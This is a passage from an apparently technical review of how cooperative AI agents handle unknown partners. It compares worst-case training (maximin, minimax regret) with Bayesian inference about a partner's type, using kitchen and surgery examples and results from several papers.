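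| How the policy was trained | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Best average over the nine programs | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| With copies of itself | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| No training (random moves) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the original nine programs, the average-trained policy had the highest average, 8.54 against 7.69 for maximin, but it lost this lead with the unseen variations.

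The maximin policy got its score mostly by defecting. The agent can earn at most 1 per round with a partner who always defects, so no policy can guarantee a total above 3. During training, the adversary kept choosing this partner, so the policy rarely trained with partners who cooperated and had not learned how to respond to them.

The agent's high average score is also poor evidence of teamwork, because it counts only the agent's own payoff. An agent that always defects against a partner who moves at random earns an average of 9 over three rounds, while the partner earns 1.5.

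The maximin policy had its largest regret, 9, when paired with its own copy. Both defected throughout and earned 3 each, although they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. The minimax-regret policy cut the largest regret by more than half and gave up only 0.38 in average payoff.

A better maximin policy exists. If the agent defects in the first round and its partner cooperates, the agent has already earned 5, so it can try cooperating without risk of ending below 3. Such a policy can't have a lower largest regret as long as the agent's own copy is on the list, although Villin and colleagues suggest that it might. To earn 3 from a constant defector, the agent must never be the first to cooperate, so the agent and its copy never start cooperating with each other.

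### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

The second experiment used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks deliver tomato soup and each earn 20 points per soup. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners that differed in how much they valued the other cook's rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. They trained ten more in the same way for the test. The scores below are for one cooking session, averaged over two kitchens.

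| How the policy was trained | Average with training partners | Average with unseen partners | Lowest with an unseen partner | Largest regret with an unseen partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Best average over the training partners | 209.7 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| With copies of itself | 124.8 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

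With unseen partners, the maximin agent delivered about ten soups on average, compared with seven or eight for the average-trained agent. With the most difficult partner, it delivered about three, while the average-trained agent delivered fewer than two. The maximin agent also had the highest average with partners from Melting Pot, a public collection of test games, at 273.8 compared with 171.8 for the average-trained agent.

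The training column complicates this result. A policy that maximises the average over the training partners should score highest with them, but the average-trained agent came third. It had evidently not finished learning after its 40 million steps, and in one kitchen it still earned almost nothing with at least one training partner.

Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. If so, part of the maximin agent's advantage comes from learning faster, and longer training might have reduced that advantage. The experiment used three training runs per method.

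The scores also show how much the results depend on the list of training partners. The maximin agent's lowest payoff was 225.3 with those partners and 66.0 with unseen ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because some of the new partners were worse cooks, since the largest regret hardly changed.

### Saboteurs and hopeless partners

The adversary in these experiments could only choose partners from a fixed list. If it could choose any partner, the worst one would be a saboteur. Suppose a third guest might come to dinner who turns off the stove, so that the robot earns 0 whatever it does. All three actions would then have a lowest payoff of 0, and maximin would give no reason to prefer one over another.

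Minimax regret solves this problem. Even the best response to the third guest earns 0, so every action has a regret of 0 with that guest, and the robot still hands out easy jobs. This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues concentrated on regret. Villin and colleagues assume for both criteria that the agent's policy makes some difference with every partner. This assumption excludes the guest at the stove, but not the constant defector who spoiled the maximin policy's training.

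To calculate regret, the designers must know how well the best response to each partner would do. In the cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues estimated this with a separate training run of 10 million steps for each of the ten partners and for a copy of the agent. That makes 110 million steps per kitchen, nearly three times as many as they used to train the agent itself. They suspect that errors in these estimates are one reason the minimax-regret agent did worse than the maximin agent.

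In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimate regret with less computation by comparing the agent's score with what the partner scores when playing with a copy of itself. To avoid saboteurs, they limit the adversary to partners produced by a generative model trained on examples of cooperation. But the estimate can mislead when partners are suboptimal. Two beginners may cook very badly together even though either could do well with a skilled helper. The estimated regret is then low, so the adversary gains little by choosing beginners, whom a household robot will often meet.

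Regret can also fail to exclude saboteurs if the adversary is allowed to invent new partners, because a partner who works well with one policy and ruins the task with any other creates a very large regret. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested this with a five-step game that either player could end at a loss. Partners trained only to maximise regret were almost certain to end the game this way in more than a third of the possible situations.

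Researchers have proposed different limits on the partners that an adversary may invent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) allows only partners that are a best response to at least one possible policy. In a coin-collecting game, the agent scored 0 after ordinary adversarial training because its partner learned to collect nothing. With the limit, the agent scored 0.65, and a version based on regret scored 0.93.

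The partners that remain can still be very hard to work with. In a small Overcooked kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues found a permitted partner with whom an agent scored 4.6, though it scored 240 with a copy of itself. In one such failure, the agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the partner went anticlockwise. The partner wasn't sabotaging the work, and a person could easily have the same habit.

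However, this rule leaves out most people who make mistakes, because someone who sometimes picks up the wrong packet is rarely playing a best response to any partner. Wang and colleagues use a rule that suits suboptimal partners better. It favours partners with whom some other agent could still do well, and it applies throughout the task, so a partner can't start well and then sabotage the rest. A forgetful cook can meet this standard if a good helper could make up for the forgetting. In the five-step game, the rule reduced the chance of sabotage to almost zero.

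Wang and colleagues also trained agents in five kitchens and an apple-collecting game, then tested them with unseen partners. A plain maximin method did best in the one kitchen where each cook had everything needed to work alone, and their own method did best in every other task. Maximin gave the worst results in the apple game and in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup without the other. It therefore seems to suit tasks in which an agent can manage without its partner.

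Minimax regret can also keep an agent from learning. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two mazes that look identical but have their goals on opposite sides. Whatever the agent does, it will go the wrong way in at least one of them, and its regret there cannot fall. An adversary that looks for the largest regret keeps choosing these two mazes, so the agent gets no practice in ordinary ones that it could learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behaviour fixed in the worst cases and then applying minimax regret again to the rest.

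These problems may help explain why regret sometimes does worse in practice, despite its advantages in theory. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared ways to choose the kitchens a cooking agent trains in. When the researchers tested the agents with a simulated person in five new kitchens, agents whose training kitchens were chosen by payoff did better than those whose kitchens were chosen by regret.

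### Does a worst-case agent also infer?

None of the agents that Villin and colleagues tested explicitly estimates a partner's goals, beliefs or limits, so their study cannot show whether preparing for the worst works better than inference. All of the test partners were programs.

Their cooking agents may still have inferred something about their partners, because they have a memory and can adapt during a session. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in similar agents. They trained agents with memory to cook with partners who worked at different speeds, and rewarded the agents only for the soup. They could not read the partner's speed from the agent's memory at the start of a session, but this became easier as the agent watched its partner. It worked much better when the agent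 could decide which job the partner did.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agents to do well on average, and their partners differed only in speed or reliability, so it is unclear whether an agent trained for the worst case would learn as much about its partner. The maximin policy in the prisoner's dilemma could also remember earlier rounds, but its training gave it little incentive to use that memory.

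## Theory: what more interactions change when the partner's habits are fixed

The effect of more rounds is easiest to see with a partner whose habits never change. In this constructed example, a robot and a person make dinner together, one round per evening. The person is equally likely to be a recipe cook or an improviser. Each evening, the robot chooses one of three actions. Laying out the ingredients for the recipe scores 10 with a recipe cook and 0 with an improviser. Laying out a wide choice of ingredients reverses those scores. Washing up scores 6 with either.

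Once the robot has chosen, the person starts to cook. A recipe cook opens the cookbook on 80% of evenings and an improviser on 20%. The robot sees this but does not see its own payoffs. If its model and starting probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives these results:

- In round one the robot has no evidence. Either way of laying out ingredients averages 5, so it washes up and earns 6.
- In round two it has one observation, which makes one type 80% probable. Laying out ingredients for that type averages 8.
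- In round three its two observations agree with probability 0.68. One type is then 94% probable, and helping that type averages 9.41. If they disagree, the robot is back at even odds and washes up. The average is 0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 6 = 8.32.
- In round four the majority of its three observations points to the right type with probability 0.896, so it averages 8.96.

A safe robot that washes up every evening earns 6 each time. After four rounds it has 24, while the inferring robot has 31.28 on average.

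### Why correct inference is never worse on average

Even in round one, the inferring robot does no worse, because it can also wash up. This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews the proof and traces the idea to earlier work, including an argument about repeated bets that the logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931.

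Without evidence, an agent has to choose one action for every observation it might have made. With evidence, it can choose a different action for each. Let f(a, e) be the payoff of action a when the agent observes e, weighted by how probable that is. Then

Σ<sub>e</sub> max<sub>a</sub> f(a, e) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> f(a, e)

In round two, the best action after an open cookbook and the best action after a closed one each contribute 4 to the left-hand side, for a total of 8. The best single action for both cases is washing up, with a total of 6.

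The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, and its average is based on the agent's own probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents that have imprecise beliefs, such as "between 30% and 70% of people improvise", instead of exact probabilities.

A worst-case designer could do better here than the safe robot, which represents a robust policy that ignores the past. The inferring robot has the same average payoff with recipe cooks as with improvisers, and no policy can beat its average over an equal mix of the two. Therefore, no policy can have a higher minimum average payoff over the two types, or a lower maximum regret. A designer who lets the policy use memory would choose the inferring robot's Bayesian policy under either worst-case criterion.

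### How the safe robot can be ahead at first

If the safe robot does better in the early rounds, either one of these assumptions is false or the average is the wrong measure.

The starting probabilities may be wrong, but the evidence eventually outweighs any starting belief that does not rule out the truth. Suppose the robot believes that 90% of people are recipe cooks when only half are. In the first two rounds it lays out the recipe's ingredients whatever it sees, and averages 5 per round. In round three it changes its mind if the cookbook has stayed closed both times, which raises its average for that round to 8. Its total is then 18, the same as the safe robot's, and it is ahead after round four.

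The robot may also trust a few observations too much. If people follow their usual habit on only 55% of evenings and the robot assumes 80%, it acts on the first observation and averages 5.5 in round two. A robot that knew the true figure would keep washing up until it had seen one way of starting on three more evenings than the other.

Exploring can lower the robot's payoff at first. Suppose the robot can see its payoffs, so that laying out the recipe's ingredients once tells it which type of person it has met. Doing this in round one earns 5 on average, a point less than washing up, but the robot then earns 10 in every later round. After two rounds it has averaged a total of 15, compared with 12 for washing up both times. If the robot will meet the person only once, it should wash up.

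Finally, some people can get bad results even when the average is good. Even with a correct model, the robot earns nothing in round two with one person in five. After four rounds, it has earned less than the safe robot with 23% of people, and with 4% it has earned only 6. Designers who care most about those people may still prefer the safe robot.

### A person the robot has no hypothesis for

A third type, the learner, opens the cookbook as often as a recipe cook but wants to do every step alone. With a learner, laying out any ingredients is worth 0, and washing up is still worth 6.

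A robot whose model includes only the two original types will misclassify the learner as a recipe cook. If the cookbook is open on eight of the first ten evenings, the robot calculates odds of 4,096 to 1 that the learner is a recipe cook rather than an improviser. The robot washes up on the first evening and on any later evening when the evidence is tied. On every other evening it helps and loses 6, for as long as the two cook together.

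*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes between not knowing which listed model is correct and doubting that any of them is. More evenings help this robot work out which listed model is correct, but it never considers that they might all be wrong.

The average effect of this depends on how common learners are. If they make up a share q of all partners, the robot's long-run average is 10(1 − q), which is above 6 if fewer than 40% of partners are learners. With equal numbers of the three types, the robot earns 6.67. Adding the missing hypothesis raises this to 7.33, although the robot still cannot tell learners from recipe cooks. At best, half of the partners who usually open the cookbook want its help, so the robot washes up for all of them and lays out ingredients only for improvisers.

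The result changes if the robot checks its own payoffs. A payoff of 0 for the recipe's ingredients rules out a recipe cook, so the robot tries the wide choice. Another 0 rules out an improviser, which leaves the robot with no hypothesis about its partner. If it then goes back to washing up, its total loss stays at 12, however many rounds follow.

Real payoffs vary, and a bad evening may just be bad luck. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies how quickly a decision maker should lose confidence in a set of models. The theory concerns one decision maker and an unknown but fixed source of outcomes, which fits a partner with fixed habits. The decision maker values an action at

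Σ<sub>q</sub> μ(q) · min<sub>p</sub> [E<sub>p</sub>(payoff) + R(p‖q)/λ]

Here μ(q) is the Bayesian probability of model q. An imaginary adversary can replace the model's prediction with a worse one, p, but incurs a penalty that grows with R(p‖q), a standard measure of how far p is from q. λ measures how much the decision maker worries that the models are wrong. For example, suppose a model predicts that an action will yield a payoff of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The action is worth 9 to someone who doesn't worry that the model is wrong, 8.4 at λ = 0.1 and 2.3 at λ = 1. A guaranteed payoff of 6 is better only at λ = 1.

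In Lanzani's theory, λ depends on how well the models have explained the past. A decision maker who never doubts the models can earn less in the long run than a safe action guarantees, as the robot does with the learner. One who compares the best model's fit with that of unrestricted alternatives has no long-run regret if one of the listed models is correct, and still secures the worst-case payoff if none is.

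The robot may never settle on one task. While it washes up, nothing surprising happens, so its confidence can recover. It may then lay out ingredients again, get another 0 and go back to washing up. Lanzani describes such cycles in monetary policy.

### How many rounds inference needs

Suppose, for illustration, that an inferring agent loses b + c/√n in round n compared with the best response. The constant b is a lasting loss from a model that does not quite fit, and c/√n is a loss from having little data, since errors in an estimate often shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A robust policy that ignores the past loses r in every round.

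Over T rounds the robust policy loses rT. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is always less than 2√T, so the inferring agent loses less than bT + 2c√T. Inference is therefore ahead in total once

T > (2c/(r − b))<sup>2</sup>

If b is at least r, inference never gets ahead. With c = 1, r = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 100 rounds, while adding up the losses exactly gives 86.

| Lasting loss b (with c = 1 and r = 0.3) | Inference does better per round after about | Inference is ahead in total after about |
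|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 rounds | 44 rounds |
| 0.1 | 25 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 0.2 | 100 rounds | 400 rounds |
| 0.25 | 400 rounds | 1,600 rounds |
| 0.3 or more | never | never |

By this formula, the inferring agent takes four times as many rounds to lead in total as it does to do better in a single round. At b = 0.1, its total is furthest behind after round 25, by about 3.6.

When b is close to the limit, a small improvement in the model makes the crossover happen much sooner. Reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 brings it forward by 1,200 rounds. Halving c, for example by starting with better probabilities, cuts the number of rounds before the crossover to a quarter, but cannot help if b is too large.

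The wait also depends on how fast the agent learns. In the example with two types, the chance of misjudging the person falls exponentially, so the early losses add up to a fixed amount however long the collaboration lasts. Halving the difference between r and b would then roughly double the wait, rather than quadruple it as in the formula. If the total loss from learning grew as T<sup>3/4</sup>, as the shortfall does in the guarantee by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, halving the difference would make the wait 16 times as long.

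The formula treats b, c and r as constant, which they probably aren't if the partner learns too. It also can't replace measured crossovers, such as those from repeated security games with people.

### What a policy without memory can lose

A fixed policy here depends only on the current situation, not on what the person did earlier. In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) prove that such a policy can fall short of the best response by any amount, even if designers choose it by minimax regret.

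A version of the kitchen example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot cannot wash up, and the right ingredients earn a reward of M. However the robot mixes the two layouts, it averages at most M/2 with one of the types, so its largest regret is at least M/2, which grows without limit as M increases. A robot with memory would average 0.8M after one observation.

Ghosh and colleagues also judge their adaptive agents by largest regret, so their result supports giving an agent memory but does not count against the worst-case criterion.

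Their agent first learns a best response to each of many types of person. After deployment, it estimates the person's type from their actions and uses the best response to the nearest type it has stored. If the stored type differs from the true one by ε, the total reward lost is at most

ε · α · r<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ) + I · √(2κε) · r<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

Here r<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward per step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The constants α and κ set how strongly rewards and the person's behaviour vary with type, and I measures how much the person's actions affect what happens next.

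The error ε has two parts. One is the error in the estimate, which plays the role of c/√n in the crossover formula and usually shrinks as the agent sees more of its partner. The other is the distance from the estimate to the nearest stored type, which plays the role of b and shrinks only if designers store more types.

The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. With γ = 0.99, as in the paper's experiment, the total reward cannot be more than 100 times r<sub>max</sub>. If I and κ are both 1, the second term alone exceeds this maximum unless ε is below 0.00005.

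In the experiment, a simulated person and an agent collected two kinds of fruit on a 5-by-5 grid. Each kind was worth between −1 and +1, and only the person knew the values. The agent lost points for getting too close to the person. It never saw its rewards, and it updated its estimate of the values after each 500-step episode. The researchers tested 441 combinations of values over 1,000 episodes.

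The adaptive agents had a much smaller worst-case loss than either of two fixed policies, one chosen by minimax regret and the other for its average performance. Both fixed policies avoided collisions by staying away from all the fruit, so they didn't help even when the person valued the fruit.

Some of the adaptive agents' estimates were still far off after 1,000 episodes, because different fruit values can make a person move in the same way. This did little harm, since the agent could still predict the person's movements. In the kitchen, recipe cooks and learners also behave alike, but confusing them does more harm because they need different help.

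The test favoured inference because the simulated people chose their moves in the noisily rational way the agent assumed, ignored the agent and never changed their habits. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, presents this noise as a model of suboptimal people, but it covers only random slips.

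*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) offers a guarantee that, with a partner unlike any in training, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it has seen. The agent judges closeness by how well each strategy predicts the partner's actions. This guarantee helps little with the learner, because the closest match is the recipe cook, and the best response to a recipe cook earns a reward of 0.

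### Learning a shared goal from a partner who makes mistakes

An agent can learn faster if it can choose the situations in which it watches a person act. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an agent that announces its policy at the start of each episode to a partner who knows the shared goal. In the main example, the partner moves a cart through a maze to collect three rewards, and the agent decides which doors to unlock. The agent does not know where the rewards are, but each choice of doors makes a new maze, and the partner's route through it gives the agent a clue about where they are.

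If the partner always responds optimally and the agent can create any maze, the partner's full response to one of those mazes reveals the goal completely. The agent cannot pick out this maze without already knowing the goal, but it can check any guess in a single episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm whose average regret falls to zero under weaker conditions, still assuming an optimal partner.

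They have no such guarantee for suboptimal partners, and they leave open how fast regret must fall. For noisily rational partners, they use Bayes' rule to estimate both the goal and β. In simulations with β = 10, the agent's regret per episode fell as it saw more episodes, and it fell much further when the agent varied the maze than when it watched the partner repeatedly in the same one. An agent may therefore learn less from ten similar interactions than from a few different ones. The study did not include a worst-case-robust agent.

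Mistakes also make planning harder, even when the agent knows the person's goal. Suppose a person can take a prize worth 3 or go into a side room, where the agent can provide a prize worth 2 or no prize. If the agent promises the smaller prize, a noisily rational person with β = 1 takes the larger one 73% of the time and averages 2.73. If it promises no prize, they take the larger one 95% of the time and average 2.86. Promising help makes the mistake more likely, but if the person goes into the side room anyway, the agent should provide the smaller prize.

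Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that for this reason there may be no policy that is best from every starting point. Their approximate planner allows for the partner's mistakes. In simulations, it did better than a planner that assumed an optimal partner, and its advantage was larger when the partner was less reliable.

### Best responses for some partners and a floor for the rest

A designer does not have to rely completely on the list of types. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose criteria for an agent that plays the same game many times. The designer names a target class of other players. After enough rounds, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average payoff should meet these standards:

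- With anyone in the target class, it is within ε of what the best response would earn.
- With anyone else, it is at least the maximin payoff minus ε.
- With a copy of itself, it is within ε of the payoff from some efficient equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that are best responses to each other and that no other such pair improves on for both players.

Powers and Shoham write about "opponents", but Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) explain in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that the word is neutral and includes cooperative players. They argue that an agent cannot learn to play well with every possible player, so it needs to guess which class of players it will face and protect itself in case the guess is wrong.

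The algorithm in the earlier paper targets players who choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It first explores to check whether the other player seems to do this. If so, it adopts a best response to the play it has observed. From then on, it monitors its average payoff and switches to the maximin policy for a while whenever the average falls too far below the maximin payoff.

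In the kitchen, the target class could be recipe cooks and improvisers, and the floor could be the 6 points the robot earns by washing up. Suppose the robot allows its average to fall half a point below the floor. With a learner, it would lay out ingredients, earn 0, wash up until its average was back to 5.5, and then try again. It would lay out ingredients about once every 12 evenings and lose an average of half a point per evening. Without the check, it would lose almost 6 points per evening. This works only if the robot can observe its payoffs, which Ghosh and colleagues assume it cannot do after deployment.

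The algorithm's guarantees hold after a number of rounds proportional to (D/ε)<sup>3</sup>/δ, where D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Halving the permitted shortfall, ε, therefore takes eight times as many rounds. If D is 10, ε is 1 and δ is 0.05, the number of rounds is 20,000 multiplied by an unstated constant.

Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament between programs in many kinds of games. Against four opponents with fixed strategies, all the learning programs did about equally well, while programs with fixed strategies, including maximin, did poorly. This supports learning over worst-case play when the other player's habits are fixed and the game is long. But the games were abstract, and Powers and Shoham's own program predicts actions from their past frequencies, a black-box model. Each game lasted 200,000 rounds, and the reported scores cover only the last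 20,000, so they leave out what the programs lost while learning.

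## Theory: what more interactions change when the partner adapts too

When the person is also learning about the robot, what the robot saw in round one may mislead it in round 100, perhaps because its own behaviour has changed how the person acts. Loftin and Oliehoek use a small game that can show this. The version below adds kitchen labels. Each evening, the robot and the person choose at the same time, and both receive the payoff shown.

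| What the robot does | Person follows the recipe | Person improvises | Person makes a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays out the recipe's ingredients | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lays out a wide choice | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the person learns by *fictitious play*, a simple rule in which a player expects the other to choose each action as often as in the past and plays the best response. The robot lays out the recipe's ingredients for 20 evenings, then a wide choice of ingredients for ten. The person still expects the recipe and keeps following it, so the robot earns 0 on all ten evenings and might conclude that this person never improvises. But the person would start to improvise after 21 evenings of wide choice, and the pair would then earn 2 every evening. If the robot had started with 100 evenings of the recipe's ingredients, the same change would take 101 evenings of wide choice.

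### Why ordinary regret is the wrong measure

Ordinary regret, or external regret, compares the agent's payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a prisoner's dilemma to show what is wrong with this measure. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.

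If two players both use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move, they cooperate for all 100 rounds and earn 60 each. Defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100, so each player has an ordinary regret of 40. But the partner would have copied the defections, so a player who always defected would have earned 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the others, or 20.8 in total. Two players who always defect have zero ordinary regret, though they earn only 20 each.

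Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret uses an impossible situation as its baseline. The other player reacts to one series of actions while the agent secretly plays another. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore use *adaptive regret*, which includes the partner's reactions:

adaptive regret = max<sub>e</sub> V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

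Here V is the agent's average payoff over infinitely many rounds, φ is the partner's strategy and π is the agent's. The alternatives e come from a fixed list, such as "always cooperate" and "always defect". With a tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating averages 0.6 and always defecting averages 0.2, so an agent that plays tit-for-tat has no adaptive regret. Arora and colleagues define a similar measure, policy regret, for a limited number of rounds.

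### One wrong move at the start

In Loftin and Oliehoek's main example, the robot may meet either of two partners. One follows the recipe as long as the robot lays out the recipe's ingredients, and the other improvises as long as the robot lays out a wide choice. If the robot even once lays out what suits the other partner, the one it is working with makes sandwiches forever. Game theorists call this kind of strategy a grim trigger.

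The robot would average 2 with either partner if it made the right choice from the start. However, any first move is wrong for one of them, and the robot then averages only 1 with that partner. Its averages with the two partners therefore add up to at most 3, so it cannot guarantee more than 1.5. It can reach 1.5 by tossing a coin before the first evening and keeping to the result. Its adaptive regret is then 0.5, however long the robot and its partner cook together.

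Inference doesn't help here, even though the person's first dish tells the robot exactly which partner it has met. If the robot guessed wrong on its first move, it loses a point every evening, even after it has identified the partner. The crossover formula for fixed habits no longer applies, because it assumes that a wrong guess affects only one evening. A designer who used maximin utility or minimax regret would also choose the coin toss.

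Only knowledge from before the first meeting can raise the average. If four in five people have the recipe trigger, a robot that always lays out the recipe's ingredients averages 1.8, though the fifth person ends up with sandwiches.

Ordinary regret measures almost none of the damage. Over 100 evenings, a robot that starts with the wrong layout and keeps it earns 99 instead of 200. Its ordinary regret is only 2, all from the first evening, because both layouts are worth 1 once the person makes sandwiches. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this for opponents. For any learning algorithm, there is an opponent whose behaviour depends only on the algorithm's first move. Against this opponent, the algorithm has no ordinary regret, but its shortfall from the best constant action grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

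### Partners who would reward commitment

Few people would make sandwiches forever because of one mistake, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider *open-ended* partners. With these partners, the long-run average payoff of repeating any one action doesn't depend on what happened before. A person who learns by fictitious play meets this condition in the kitchen game, because they eventually match whichever layout the robot keeps to. With such a partner, the robot can always recover from a mistake, but it still has to find out which action is worth repeating.

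Earlier algorithms do this by trying each action for a while. Their guarantees assume that after s rounds of the same action, the average payoff is within c/s<sup>r</sup> of its long-run value, whatever happened earlier. The constants c and r determine how long each trial must be.

Fictitious play breaks this assumption, because the longer the two have already played together, the longer the trial has to be. One algorithm allows the necessary trial to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds so far, but with fictitious play it can grow in direct proportion to that number.

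Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action with every open-ended partner. Their proof uses a game with N actions, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner knows the agent's algorithm and at first chooses at random, which gives the agent an average of 1/N whatever it does. What happens next depends on the algorithm:

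- If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner waits until it has almost certainly done so. The partner then starts to match one action, the one on which the algorithm was least likely to settle. The agent will probably never try it again, so it continues to average 1/N.
- If the algorithm never settles, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with its current action and starts to match it only after that. The agent almost always switches too soon. If it stays longer next time, the partner lengthens the commitment needed.

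In the second case, an agent that repeated any single action would eventually earn 1 in every round. But an agent that does this may instead face the partner from the first case.

Some algorithms choose at random whether to settle. For these too, there is always a partner with whom

adaptive regret ≥ ½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]<sup>2</sup>

where δ can be as small as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The highest possible payoff is 1.

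The theorem still holds if the measure of regret does not penalize the agent for the lasting effects of early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek define such a measure by comparing the agent's payoff with what a fixed action could still guarantee after the worst possible start. This removes the regret in the sandwich example, where a fixed action can guarantee a payoff of only 1 after a wrong start. It makes no difference with open-ended partners, because no mistake with them has permanent effects.

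### How far real people resemble these partners

The partner in the proof must predict the agent's behaviour extremely well, and for some algorithms no computer program may be able to do this. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt only when they have a reason to. Someone who is sure that the robot will always lay out the recipe's ingredients gains nothing by planning a punishment, so following the recipe is an equally good and simpler strategy. Researchers could also assume a limit on how many steps of "what does the robot think I will do?" a person works through. Loftin and Oliehoek don't prove that either assumption makes learning possible.

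People also forget, so a partner may react only to the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues show that the agent can then learn by repeating each action for more than m rounds and judging it by its average result over that period. With a fixed number of actions to choose from, the agent's total shortfall compared with always playing the best single action grows as T<sup>2/3</sup> over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about eight times as many rounds.

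A short memory isn't enough if people also react to their own past actions. For example, the person with the recipe trigger needs to remember only yesterday. If they made a sandwich yesterday, or the robot laid out a wide choice, they make a sandwich today.

Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. Once the last L rounds are fixed, anything earlier can change the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ<sup>L+1</sup>). If γ is 0.5, events more than five rounds ago can raise the probability by at most 1.6%. If γ is 0.9, it takes 43 rounds for the possible change to fall below 1%. They prove that learning requires some limit on memory, and they give algorithms that work under this particular limit if further conditions hold, such as the other players changing their strategies slowly.

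### Learning from people who already work well together

Surgeons who have never met can often operate together because their training gave them the same conventions. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, consider a hospital that wants an AI agent to act as the second surgeon. The agent can study records of operations by pairs of human surgeons before it joins an operation.

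A population is called *socially intelligent* if its members are consistent and compatible. Consistent members keep their ordinary regret low, whoever their partner is. Two members are compatible if together they do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium, the same standard that Powers and Shoham set for an agent and its copy.

In one of the paper's examples, an experienced surgeon works with an inexperienced one. The payoffs depend on which two approaches they combine, but not on who takes which.

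| Approaches in the operation | Payoff to the experienced surgeon | Payoff to the inexperienced surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 4 | 2 |
| One fast, one balanced | 5 | 4 |
| One fast, one cautious | 3 | 3 |
| Both balanced | 6 | 6 |
| One balanced, one cautious | 4 | 5 |
| Both cautious | 7 | 7 |

If both choose the balanced approach, neither can gain by changing alone, so their ordinary regret is zero, even though both would do better if they were both cautious. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore score the agent by its *altruistic regret*, the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would get in an efficient equilibrium (the worst one for the partner, if there are several). In this game, an agent that settles on the balanced approach with an inexperienced partner has an altruistic regret of 1 per operation. If the agent is always fast, the partner can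 get at most 4, so the altruistic regret is at least 3.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Consistent people may settle into a poor equilibrium and never reveal what they want, and then even unlimited records may not help. Compatible people may refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't make the right series of moves, a kind of handshake that shows knowledge of the local conventions. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), connects this second case to the impossibility theorem.

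An agent may need a very large number of recorded pairings to learn a handshake. With four actions and a six-round handshake, the paper's lower bound on altruistic regret doesn't start to fall until the agent has seen about 240 pairings. With 11 rounds, that number rises to about 59,000.

If people are both consistent and compatible, the agent can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit:

1. Use the records to imitate a member of the population for the first M rounds.
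2. Pick one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner chose it in those rounds.
3. Find how often the agent chose each of its own actions when the partner chose that one.
4. Choose actions with those frequencies for the rest of the collaboration.

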